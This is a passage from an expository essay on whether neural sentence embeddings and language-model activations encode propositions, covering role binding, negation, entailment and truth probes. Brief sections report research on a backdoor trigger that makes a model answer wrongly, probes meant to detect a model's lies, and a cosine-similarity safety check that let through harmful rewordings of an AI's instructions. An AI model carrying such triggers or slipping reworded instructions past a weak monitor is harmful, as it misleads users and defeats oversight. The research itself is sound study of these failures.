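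Fodor and McLaughlin replied that tensor products don't contain their parts in the sense that matters. On their definition, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. "Dog" occurs whenever someone writes "The dog bit the man". But in the matrix with overlapping roles, neither column is the dog's vector, which appears only after someone multiplies the matrix by (1, −1). They argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything, so a process can't be sensitive to it. Fodor still compared Smolensky's solution to the offer of a free lunch in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997).

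Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that processes can respond only to parts that occur explicitly seems too strict. The matrix's numbers are there, and they differ depending on who bit whom, so a later layer that multiplies the matrix by (1, −1) will respond to the dog. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), observes that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argue for their claim. He treats it as an open empirical question and notes that Chalmers had already claimed to have built a network that was a counterexample. But Aydede also thinks that how a system stores its parts is a detail of implementation, so a network that combined parts systematically and processed them according to their arrangement would have a language of thought, though a new and interesting kind.

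Whether trained networks bind fillers to roles at all matters more here than whether to call such a network a symbol system. Smolensky showed that vectors can encode roles, but he designed his vectors by hand, and training may not produce similar ones.

### Encoders and swapped roles

Examples in the skip-thought paper suggest that its vectors may not reliably record who did what to whom. For pairs of sentences from SICK, Kiros and colleagues list people's relatedness ratings next to the ratings that their classifier predicted. People rated "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle" only 2.6 out of 5, but the classifier predicted 4.4. It predicted the same score for two sentences that differed only in that one had "acrobatics" where the other had "tricks", which people rated 4.3. It did better when one sentence was about a large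 duck that flies over a rocky stream and the other was about a large stream full of rocks, ducks and flies. It predicted 3.1, and people gave 2.7. There are only a few such examples, and they don't isolate roles, because "performing tricks" and "tricking" also differ in meaning.

In 2018, Allyson Ettinger and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They used a program to generate sentences with known structures, and a classifier had to tell from each sentence's vector whether a given noun was the agent of a given verb, for instance whether the professor did the helping. The sentences varied in grammar, so the classifier couldn't rely on which noun came first. It did only somewhat better than guessing with Skip-thought vectors and barely better with InferSent vectors, although both encoders preserved well which words a sentence contained.

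In the same year, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found a likely reason for InferSent's trouble. They gave it contradictory pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". InferSent's classifier tended to label such pairs as entailment, because sentences in its training data that shared most of their words usually entailed each other. When the researchers added comparisons like these to the training data, it learned to handle them and did no worse on the original task. The failure therefore came from what InferSent had learned, not from a limit on what its vectors could hold.

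Paraphrase datasets had a similar gap. In 2019, Yuan Zhang, Jason Baldridge and Luheng He at Google published PAWS, a set of 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. Some pairs are paraphrases, and others, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", are not. Leading models trained on earlier datasets got fewer than 40% of the pairs right. Training on PAWS raised this to 85%, but only for models that took enough of the context into account. Many of these models processed the two sentences together, so the result doesn't show that a separate vector for each sentence would be enough to tell whether they are paraphrases.

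*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models, which give each sentence its own vector. The researchers' program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph, and turns it back into English. Swapping two roles, for example, turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". A model passes if it places the original closer to a paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", than to the altered sentence. The researchers kept an altered sentence only if another model gave at least a 90% probability that it contradicted the original. Two people checked 200 of these sentences and agreed that the meaning had changed in almost all of them.

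The 29 embedding models failed on 20.8% of the swapped roles, so they usually detected the change, even though the altered sentence shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. That is still a high failure rate for a difference that English speakers notice. The models failed less often when the program deleted a detail (10.3%) or replaced a word with a more general one (8.7%). Their overall scores also dropped sharply when the paraphrases used very different words from the originals, which suggests that word overlap still strongly influenced the vectors.

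A high rank on the MTEB leaderboard did not guarantee a good result. The model that ranked best among small models in October 2024 came twentieth of the 29 in this test. The best model in the test was sentence-t5-large, which is of similar size.

### Roles in the vectors of language models

Unlike embedding models, language models are not trained on similarity, and the cosines between their vectors reflect roles even less. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly be the one acting. They compared each with its passive version, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and with the reversed event, "The author saved the lawyer". A model passes the invariance test only if the original sentence's vector is closer to the passive version's than to the reversed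 sentence's.

BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon all gave the reversed event a vector closer to the original's than the passive version's was. In Llama 2 this held for an estimated 77% to 91% of such sentences, and in BERT for nearly all of them. The researchers used the activation at the full stop, or at the special token that BERT provides for the whole sentence, but averaging over all the tokens gave similar results. The 117 people whose ratings they analysed instead rated the passive version as closer to the original than the reversed event was. On average, they rated the reversed event no closer to the original than a passive sentence that used synonyms and also reversed the roles.

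Because cosine similarity can miss information that a vector contains, Denning and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same roles or opposite ones. They used 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They tested the classifiers on structures that were not in the training data. Using the models' activations, the classifiers were less than 60% accurate in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

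It did much better with BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each word's vector takes from each other word. With the weights of the best of BERT's 144 attention heads, it was right 79% of the time. In that head, the verb gives more weight to the agent than to the patient in most of the structures. BERT thus computes who gave the milk to whom, but little of this information is in the vector that is supposed to summarise the sentence. Even among people, only about 70% rated pairs with the same roles as more similar.

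All four models are old by now, and none had further training on human feedback. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for structure in newer models with a different method. They asked whether a tensor product could predict the vectors. Their *tensor product encoder* learns a vector for each filler and each role, binds and adds them as Smolensky proposed, and then applies a learned matrix *W* and a constant *b*:

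$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}=W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big)+\mathbf{b}$$

Here "vec" means writing the matrix out as one long list. The matrix *W* can compress this list to the size of the model's own vectors. For short sentences, this deals with Smolensky's problem of length.

The method worked well on small recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse lists of six numbers. When Zhang and McCoy replaced a network's state with the tensor product's prediction of it, the decoder still produced the correct list 99.97% of the time. Nobody had designed these networks to bind numbers to positions, so training can produce something like Smolensky's scheme.

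The English sentences had the form "The actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of the current embedding models ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, it explained over 60% of the variation in the vectors at the full stop. Replacing one subject with another also shifted ModernBERT's vectors in much the same direction regardless of the rest of the sentence, with an average cosine of 0.89 between the shifts.

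Zhang and McCoy then tested whether the language models use this structure. They gave a model the text "The actor will see the student. The student will be seen by the", which it should complete with "actor". In *activation patching*, researchers replace one activation with the corresponding one from a run on another text. Here the other text was about a linguist, and they checked whether the answer changed to "linguist". Zhang and McCoy also patched using a difference between the two activations that they calculated from their formula. Across layers and positions, the results correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher in all three models.

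These results are weaker evidence for shared parts than they seem. In the patching experiments, each filler vector had 128 numbers, while the vocabulary had only 82 words. With more numbers than words, the formula can fit any model that adds one vector for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object. It would fit even if the vectors for "linguist" as subject and "linguist" as object had nothing in common, which is the scheme of atomic features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. A better test is to leave some pairs of word and role out of training, so that the formula has to predict, say, the vector for "linguist" as object from sentences in which "linguist" is only a subject. Zhang and McCoy report that the formula generalised to pairs it had not seen, though they describe the experiment as exploratory.

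In the template, the agent is also always the grammatical subject and the second word of the sentence. A model that recorded only word positions could fit the formula just as well. It would give "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" different structures, as the models in Denning and colleagues' experiment seem to do. There is good evidence that current models systematically bind words to something, but it is less clear that they bind them to the roles of biter and bitten.

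### States and bindings spread over several words

A language model may not need to record who did what to whom in one vector at the end of a sentence, because attention gives it access to the activations for earlier words. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas looked for the content of whole texts in these earlier activations. They gave the language models BART and T5 texts that described changing situations. In one set of texts, someone pours coloured liquids between beakers or empties the beakers.

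Their probe judged whether a statement, such as "the second beaker is empty", was true, false or undetermined after the events so far. It was right much more often than guessing would have been. The most useful activations were at the words that had introduced the beaker, not at the words describing what happened to it later. This is possible because the encoders in BART and T5 process the whole text at once, so the activation at an early word can reflect later events.

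The researchers also tested whether the models used this information. They combined activations from a text in which someone had emptied the first beaker with activations from a text in which someone had emptied the second. The instructions the model then wrote tended to fit a situation in which both beakers were empty, though neither text described one. This is evidence that the model represented the two beakers' states separately enough to be recombined, and that it used them when writing. However, the probe was trained on a small world of beakers, and it often got part of the situation wrong.

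Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt asked in 2023 how a model records which facts belong together. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. They proposed that models of the LLaMA and Pythia families do this by adding a matching tag, a *binding vector*, to each member of a pair:

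$$\begin{aligned}\text{Alice}&:\;\mathbf{f}_{\text{Alice}}+\mathbf{b}_1 &\qquad \text{France}&:\;\mathbf{g}_{\text{France}}+\mathbf{c}_1\\ \text{Bob}&:\;\mathbf{f}_{\text{Bob}}+\mathbf{b}_2 &\qquad \text{Thailand}&:\;\mathbf{g}_{\text{Thailand}}+\mathbf{c}_2\end{aligned}$$

The vectors **b**₁ and **c**₁ can differ, as long as the model matches them when it looks up the answer.

Several experiments support this account:

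- **Replacing a name.** Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "Alice" with those of the first person in another text. The model then answered as if the new person lived in France. The name's activation therefore doesn't contain the country, only a tag that any first person would have.
- **Changing positions.** They made the model treat the words as if they stood in a different order. The answers mostly stayed the same, so the tags don't just record where a word is in the text.
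- **Swapping the tags.** They estimated the difference **b**₂ − **b**₁ by averaging over many texts, then added it at "Alice" and subtracted it at "Bob". The model now answered that Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the tags on the countries, the two changes cancelled out and the original answers returned. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect.

The swap is the kind of experiment needed for the test of use, and the answer changed as the researchers had predicted. The same difference vector also worked for many names and countries, so the result was consistent, as the structure test requires. Large enough models in both families showed the pattern. But Feng and Steinhardt also found that a model bound things differently in one question-answering task, so matching tags are not the only method models use.

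In "The dog bit the man", a tensor product with Smolensky's roles marks the dog as agent, while a binding vector only marks that two things belong together. This is enough for "Alice lives in France", because a country can't live in a person. But a shared binding vector would connect the dog, the man and the biting in both "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", so the model would need something else to record who bit whom.

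### Propositional probes

In 2024, Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used these results to build probes that produce whole propositions, which can be true or false, unlike single words. From a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, a propositional probe should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, read single words out of activations, so their output can leave open who has which job.

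The probes assemble each proposition from activations at different words:

1. At every word, small probes check for a known name, country, occupation or food. Most words contain none of these.
2. The program compares the activation for each country, occupation or food with the activation for each name. It uses only a *binding subspace*, a set of directions in which things that belong together are similar. "Nurse" should be close to "Greg" there, and far from "Laura".
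3. It assigns each item to the name that matches best, and the kind of item determines the predicate. An occupation gives WorksAs, and a country gives LivesIn.

The researchers found the binding subspace by changing the activations of a name and an item together and measuring which directions affected the model's answers. The method therefore identifies directions the model uses, not just ones a probe can decode.

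All the training texts followed simple templates. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the texts as short stories, and translated them into Spanish. The probes made more mistakes on both, but still recovered most of the propositions. This result is better evidence for invariance than a high cosine between paraphrases, because the propositions stayed the same while the wording, order and language changed. It also suggests that the probes are unlikely to have learned only the word order of the templates.

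The propositions from the probes stayed closer to the text than the model's own answers did when the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, when a hidden trigger that the researchers had trained into the model made it give wrong answers, and when stereotypes about men's and women's jobs distorted its answers. If Greg was the nurse in the story, the probe would tend to identify Greg as the nurse even when the model named Laura.

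These cases suggest that a model can register what a text states and still answer something else. Instructions that come after the story are weaker evidence for this than the trigger and the stereotypes. A model that processes text from left to right computes the activations for the story before it reaches a later instruction, so the instruction can't distort them. The trigger and the stereotypes could have affected how the model processed the story itself. Even in those cases, a correct reading of the story doesn't show that the model takes it to be true, because the activations would also yield WorksAs(Greg, nurse) if the text were a novel.

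The probes also cover only a fixed list of names, countries, occupations and foods, so they would fail on a text about a beekeeper if "beekeeper" weren't on the list. Each predicate links a person to a country, occupation or food, so the program never has to determine which of two people fills which role. In Bit(dog, man), either one could fill either role, and a binding subspace that showed only that the dog and the man belong together would not distinguish this from Bit(man, dog). The texts were also short and described only two people.

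How language models track who did what can depend on the length of the text. In 2025, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger studied nine language models on ten tasks in which the models had to keep track of, for example, who loves pie and who loves jam. With only a few pairs, the models mostly found a person by the pair's place in the list. As the lists grew, this became unreliable for pairs in the middle, and the models relied more on two other methods. One looks up the person through the food, and the other uses a direct pointer to the person. A probe built around only one of these methods could therefore work on a two-person story and fail on a longer one, even if the model can still identify who loves pie.

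## Negation, entailment and the critics of vector semantics

A vector that records who bit whom still fails the test of truth relations unless some fixed operation on vectors can determine which sentences follow from which. Researchers have mostly tried cosine similarity, which does badly, partly for mathematical reasons that apply to every encoder.

### What a similarity score cannot express

Cosine similarity is symmetric and entailment is not, so training cannot make a cosine show which of two sentences entails the other. Contradiction is symmetric, so it needs a separate argument. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a town had 1,200 residents in 2010, a paraphrase of it, and a sentence that gives the number as 1,400. If a high cosine meant contradiction, the first two sentences would both be close to the third. They would then be close to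 each other and wrongly marked as contradictory. The argument is not quite rigorous, because two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.9 with a third can have a cosine as low as 0.62 with each other.

Giving contradictory sentences a *low* cosine doesn't work either. The vectors for a sentence and its negation could point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. But the town could also have had 1,600 residents, and three vectors cannot all point in opposite directions. The lowest cosine that all three pairs can share is −0.5, and for *n* sentences that all contradict one another it is −1/(*n* − 1). With a thousand possible populations, that is about −0.001, practically the same as the cosine of 0 between unrelated vectors at right angles.

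### Entailment as an order

An operation on vectors doesn't have to be symmetric. Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, proposed vectors without negative numbers, in which one sentence entails another if each of its numbers is at least as large as the corresponding number in the other. They measure how far a pair **x**, **y** is from satisfying this condition with a penalty:

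$$E(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\sum_i \max(0,\;y_i-x_i)^2$$

Suppose "The dog bit the man" has the vector (3, 1), "The cat bit the man" has (1, 3) and "Someone was bitten" has (1, 1). The penalty from "The dog bit the man" to "Someone was bitten" is 0, so the first sentence entails the second. In the other direction the penalty is (3 − 1)² = 4, so the second doesn't entail the first. The penalty between the dog sentence and the cat sentence is 4 both ways, so neither entails the other. Taking the larger number in each position gives (3, 3), which entails all three sentences and could stand for "The dog and the cat bit the man".

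Vendrov and colleagues tested the idea on the labelled sentence pairs that Conneau and colleagues later used for InferSent. Order embeddings correctly classified 88.6% of new pairs as entailment or not, compared with 79.3% for the same model with cosine similarity. Always answering "no" would be right about two thirds of the time, so the asymmetric penalty made a substantial difference. A small neural network given both sentences' skip-thought vectors and the difference between them did almost as well, at 87.7%.

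These figures leave out contradiction, because Vendrov and colleagues labelled both contradictory and unrelated pairs "not entailment". Their order cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair. For any two vectors, taking the larger number at each position gives a third vector that entails both, so the scheme treats "The dog bit the man" and "The dog did not bite the man" as if both could be true. In the table of possible worlds, however, these two sentences never have a 1 in the same column.

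A classifier with three labels can learn to recognise contradiction, but its accuracy may depend little on comparing the sentences. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, trained a simple classifier on pairs of vectors from a small current embedding model, and it was right 71% of the time. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues found that a classifier given only the second sentence of each pair was right about 67% of the time. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words like "nobody", which revealed the label. InferSent's 84.5% is better evidence because it is well above that 67%.

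Banerjee and Usbeck ran into the same problem with a score for contradiction. Their program describes each text by a few learned "slots". A slot might hold the town's population, for example, and two texts clash if they have different values in it. A plain dot product can compute the clash if the program encodes the stored text and the query differently. It stores a value *d* as (*d*², 1, *d*) and turns the query's value *q* into (1, *q*², −2*q*). Their dot product is

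$$d^2+q^2-2qd=(q-d)^2$$

This gives 0.04 for populations of 1.2 and 1.4 thousand, and 0 for two populations of 1.2 thousand. So vectors can express more than cosine similarity measures.

When Banerjee and Usbeck replaced every query's slots with the average over all queries, their program kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over cosine on three standard benchmarks, so it had mostly learned to recognize the style of contradictions written by GPT-4. They then built a test from real Wikipedia edits in which every passage contradicts one query and agrees with another, so style cannot reveal the contradiction. Their program found the contradiction three times as often as the best earlier method, mainly by keeping track of the numbers in each sentence. Only 1% of the test queries involve an added or removed negation, so the result is evidence that vectors can register changed facts, but not that they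 can support logic in general.

### How encoders treat "not"

People rated the relatedness of "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" and "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish" at 3.4 out of 5, and Kiros and colleagues' classifier predicted 3.8 from the skip-thought vectors. When the second sentence was "A sea turtle is hunting for food", both scores were 4.5. The vectors evidently registered the "not". But these scores measure relatedness, not agreement, and later tests are more demanding.

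In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) collected pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. In one pair, the first document says that steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that steel replaced nickel there too. One query asks which countries did not replace nickel, and the other asks which did. A system passes only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. No encoder that gives each text a single vector scored above 12%. These encoders did worse than guessing because they gave the two documents nearly identical vectors, and so tended to rank the same document first for both queries.

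van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer systems:

| System | Pairs with both queries right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used encoder | 8.1% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B, the best single-vector encoder | 39.0% |
| The best specialised ranking model, which reads query and document together | 65.2% |
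| o3-mini, a language model that reads the query and both documents | 77.3% |

Reading the texts together usually helps, though not always. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), researchers used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to retrieve arguments on one side of a question. Its stance error rate was 39.7%, and a second model that read the query and argument together lowered it only to 38.5%.

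Encoders can learn to be more sensitive to negation. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on sentences paired with negated and hedged versions, and its NevIR score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%. Before training, it rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). After training, the similarity scores were 0.39 and 0.85. However, the model's average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43 to 36. Training on negation may also generalize poorly. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained a similar encoder on NevIR's own examples, it reached about 50% on NevIR but did not improve on queries with exclusions, such as one asking for Dutch flowers besides tulips.

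Part of the apparent blindness to negation comes from how researchers build the tests. People usually negate a sentence by adding or changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. A measure that responds to wording will therefore rate the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their negations and with other sentences that people had rated for similarity. When people had rated the other sentence between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the encoders still placed the negation closer about half the time. Adeola tested a more extreme contrast, between rewrites that kept the facts but were about five times as long as the original and near-copies with one false detail, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". The encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original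 in 99.6% of cases.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same proportion of words with the original. The two best of nine encoder configurations placed the paraphrase closer to the original in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The test had only ten pairs of each kind, so these figures are rough, but Banerjee and Usbeck's Wikipedia test supports the same conclusion. Its two candidate passages are nearly identical, and plain cosine ranked the one that agrees with the query first 98.8% of the time. This ranking makes cosine useless for finding contradictions, but it is the result needed to pass the invariance test.

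Matched wording is rare in practice, however. Frias examined a real safety check meant to stop an AI system from changing the meaning of its instructions when it reworded them. The check approved a change from withholding a study drug to administering it, because the two instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and it missed all 56 harmful changes in the test.

Several results suggest that the vectors encode negation but that cosine similarity gives it too little weight. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes two nearly identical sentences whose SONAR vectors have a cosine of 0.96, which rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. Yet SONAR's decoder can turn such vectors back into sentences, so the vectors presumably encode the "not". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines encoders that map images and captions into one space. It subtracts the vector for "X" from the vector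 for "not X" and finds that the differences point in roughly the same direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62.

*NSFL* (2026) uses such differences to improve search. Suppose a plain query scores document A at 0.82 and document B at 0.80, and its negated version scores them at 0.81 and 0.805. The negated query should rank B first but still ranks A first. The method doubles the negated query's scores and subtracts the plain query's scores, which gives 0.80 for A and 0.81 for B. On NevIR this raised the share of fully correct pairs by 19 to 25 points. The method needs both versions of the query but adds no information about the documents, so the vectors must already have distinguished them.

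### What makes two networks' vectors mean the same

The negation tests thus show problems with cosine similarity and with training data that does little to make encoders sensitive to "not", both of which better measures and better data could fix. Only an objection to vectors as such would count against Hinton's proposal in principle. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore made one in 1992.

Fodor and Lepore were criticizing Paul Churchland's *state-space semantics*. On this theory, the content of a mental state is its position in a space with one axis for each neuron, and two people share a concept if it has similar positions in their two spaces. Fodor and Lepore asked what "similar positions" could mean for two brains with different neurons. Comparing positions requires first matching the axes of one brain to those of the other. If two axes match because they represent the same property,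 the theory has assumed the sameness of content that it was meant to explain. Artificial networks have the same problem. Two encoders that differ only in their random starting weights will usually give the same sentence quite different vectors, and the cosine between a vector of 768 numbers and one of 4,096 is undefined.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 by comparing distances instead of positions. Suppose one network puts red 1 unit from orange, orange 4 from blue, and red 5 from blue. If the distances in another network are 2, 8 and 10, the two lists correlate perfectly, even if the networks have different axes or different numbers of them. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours, with different input codes and different numbers of internal units. The distances between colours were highly correlated across the networks.

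Researchers have since found this on a much larger scale. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues built a program that converts one text encoder's vectors into another's without using any examples of the same text encoded by both. The converted vectors had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the correct ones. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that even image and language models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, though the overlap the researchers measured was still small.

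Fodor and Lepore's claim that nobody could compare contents across different networks therefore looks wrong. But matching distances don't establish that either network represents propositions. If two encoders both put a sentence close to its negation, their spaces will match in that respect too. Distances also don't determine what the points are about. Someone with an atlas may be able to identify unnamed cities from a table of the distances between them, but nothing in the table makes it about cities rather than stars.

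Something outside the vector space must determine what a vector is about. The same is true of a symbol, because nothing about the shape of a mental word for dogs makes it about dogs. Fodor's answer was that the word is about dogs because dogs cause people to use it in the right kind of way. If this works for symbols, it could work for vectors, so this problem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

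### The octopus and the limits of text

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text alone cannot supply this outside connection. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts to answer one of the speakers in the other's place. It can manage small talk, and when she describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can reply that this is a great idea, but it couldn't build one. Then a bear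 attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus does not know what bears and sticks are, so it cannot work out a useful answer.

Current language models do give sensible advice about bears. This weakens the prediction more than the argument, because the models were trained on a great deal of text about bears and weapons, and many were also trained on images. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill challenged the argument itself, replying that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can reveal. Anders Søgaard also challenged it, arguing that the octopus could work out what its words refer to because language and image spaces have partly matching structures.

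William Merrill and colleagues asked more specifically whether text contains information about entailment. In 2022 they proved that one could extract entailments from an ideal language model's probabilities if speakers always avoided saying what they had already implied. Such speakers would have little reason to add "Someone was bitten" after "The dog bit the man". In 2024 Merrill and others tested real models and were able to predict entailments well above chance, so text does contain some information about entailment. But the relation was the opposite of what the theory predicted, apparently because people repeat themselves more than it assumed.

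Neural vectors may encode negation only weakly. Repplinger, Beinborn and Zuidema (2018), in *Vector-space models of words and sentences*, point out that contrasting expressions tend to occur in very similar contexts, so a program that learns only from context has little basis for distinguishing them. They add that people can understand the negation of a sentence without having seen the contexts in which that negation usually appears.

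The psychologists Lake and Murphy (2020) make a related criticism in *Word meaning in minds and machines*. They accept that language systems model the similarity of words fairly well, but object that these systems tie words too closely to patterns in text and too loosely to people's goals and beliefs. For example, when Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog, her listener infers that someone has to feed him and let him out. On Lake and Murphy's account, a word points to a concept, which gives access to such knowledge and connects the word to perception and action. This lets a person respond to "That knife is dirty" by bringing a clean one.

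Both criticisms are about learning from text alone, not about vectors. A program that learned logical formulas from text alone would have the octopus's problem too, and a network connected to cameras and robotic hands could still use vectors. Lake and Murphy also do not address what whole sentences entail.

### Whether a sentence vector should have truth conditions

Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, argue that vectors should not be expected to capture entailment. They distinguish what an expression means in general from what a speaker means by it on one occasion, and they hold that truth and entailment belong to what the speaker means. "The red cat is chasing a mouse" can be about a cat with orange fur or a cat covered in red paint, and in the right setting it can describe a red car behind a motorbike. They argue that these uses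 have only the words in common, so a vector that summarises how people use an expression is a good model of its general meaning.

They also illustrate the point with single words. Being a cat entails being an animal, but a vector learned from text summarises the *word* "cat", and being the word "cat" doesn't entail being the word "animal".

If Westera and Boleda are right, failing the test of truth relations is not a defect in a sentence embedding. But their defence also implies that the embedding doesn't encode a proposition, as the example of two speakers saying "I'm hungry" already suggested. We would have to look for propositions in the vectors that a network computes for one utterance in its context. Westera and Boleda describe networks of this kind, which combine word vectors with an image to find what a speaker is referring to.

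They may also concede more than they need to. In almost any ordinary use of "The dog bit the man", someone was bitten. A good summary of those uses could preserve this without specifying which dog and which man the speaker meant.

### Truth conditions built into vectors

Other researchers have tried to give vectors truth conditions, which Westera and Boleda think vectors don't need. They start from the work of the logician Richard Montague, who showed around 1970 how to translate a sentence into logic step by step, following its grammar. As Repplinger and colleagues explain, his method handles sentence structure well but explains little about what words mean, while word vectors have the opposite strengths.

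In 2010, Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark combined word vectors with grammar using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. A verb like "bit" needs a noun on each side to make a sentence. In their model, each noun is a vector, and the verb is an array of numbers that turns two noun vectors into a sentence vector. The grammar of the sentence determines which vectors and arrays are multiplied together.

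In the simplest case, the result is just a truth value. Let the dog be (1, 0) and the man (0, 1), and let "bit" be a matrix with a 1 wherever the thing in that row bit the thing in that column. If only the dog did any biting, "The dog bit the man" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=1$$

Swapping the two nouns gives 0, so "The man bit the dog" is false. If the sentence space is slightly larger, with separate directions for true and false, "not" is a matrix that swaps those directions.

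If a proposition were a single truth value, all true sentences would express the same proposition. Giving the verb a different matrix for each possible world avoids this, because the sentence then gets a truth value for each world. For the five worlds in the earlier table, the results for "The dog bit the man" are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which match its row. The method then follows the grammar, distinguishes the two roles and gets the entailments right, using only multiplication and addition.

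This works because someone has specified who bit whom in every world. When researchers instead learn the verb's numbers from text, for example by adding up products of the vectors for its subjects and objects, the results reflect how typical dogs are of things that bite men. Negating a sentence by swapping true and false then has no obvious counterpart. The arrays also become very large, since a single verb needs 27 million numbers if each noun and each sentence has 300. The categorical models therefore show that vectors as such can have truth conditions, but not whether a network can learn such vectors from text.

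## Directions for true and false in language models

To pass the test of attitude, a model's activations must indicate whether the model accepts a content as true. Researchers have looked for such a signal using statements that are easy to check, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".

Distinguishing true statements from false ones can help a model predict text. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that a text is likely to follow the statement that the sun orbits the Earth by calling it an old misconception, but is more likely to follow the correct statement by moving on to other planets. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe another way the distinction can help. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tended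 to occur with other true ones, and false statements with other false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, but took much longer to learn to separate true from false statements with a linear boundary, which helped it predict the text that followed.

### Classifiers trained on labelled sentences

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by substituting a value from another row. For example, they changed the atomic number of hydrogen from 1 to 34. They ran each sentence through a language model, recorded the activation at the end of the sentence, and trained a small neural network to predict from it whether the sentence was true. They always tested this classifier on a topic left out of its training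 data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts.

The classifier was right 71% of the time on average with the best layer of OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, and 83% of the time with LLaMA-2-7B. Guessing would be right half the time. A classifier trained on BERT's vectors was right only 54% of the time, as was OPT itself when the researchers showed it a few labelled examples and asked whether a sentence was true. The method's accuracy on 245 sentences that OPT had written was at most 64%, or 71% after the researchers adjusted the threshold for "true". Some of these sentences had no clear truth value, such as the claim that Lima gets an hour of sunshine a day, which is false on average but true in winter.

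Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the larger LLaMA 30b and got similar accuracies. They then tested the classifiers on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for scientific facts.

| Layer | Original sentences | Negated sentences | Negated sentences, after extra training |
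|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

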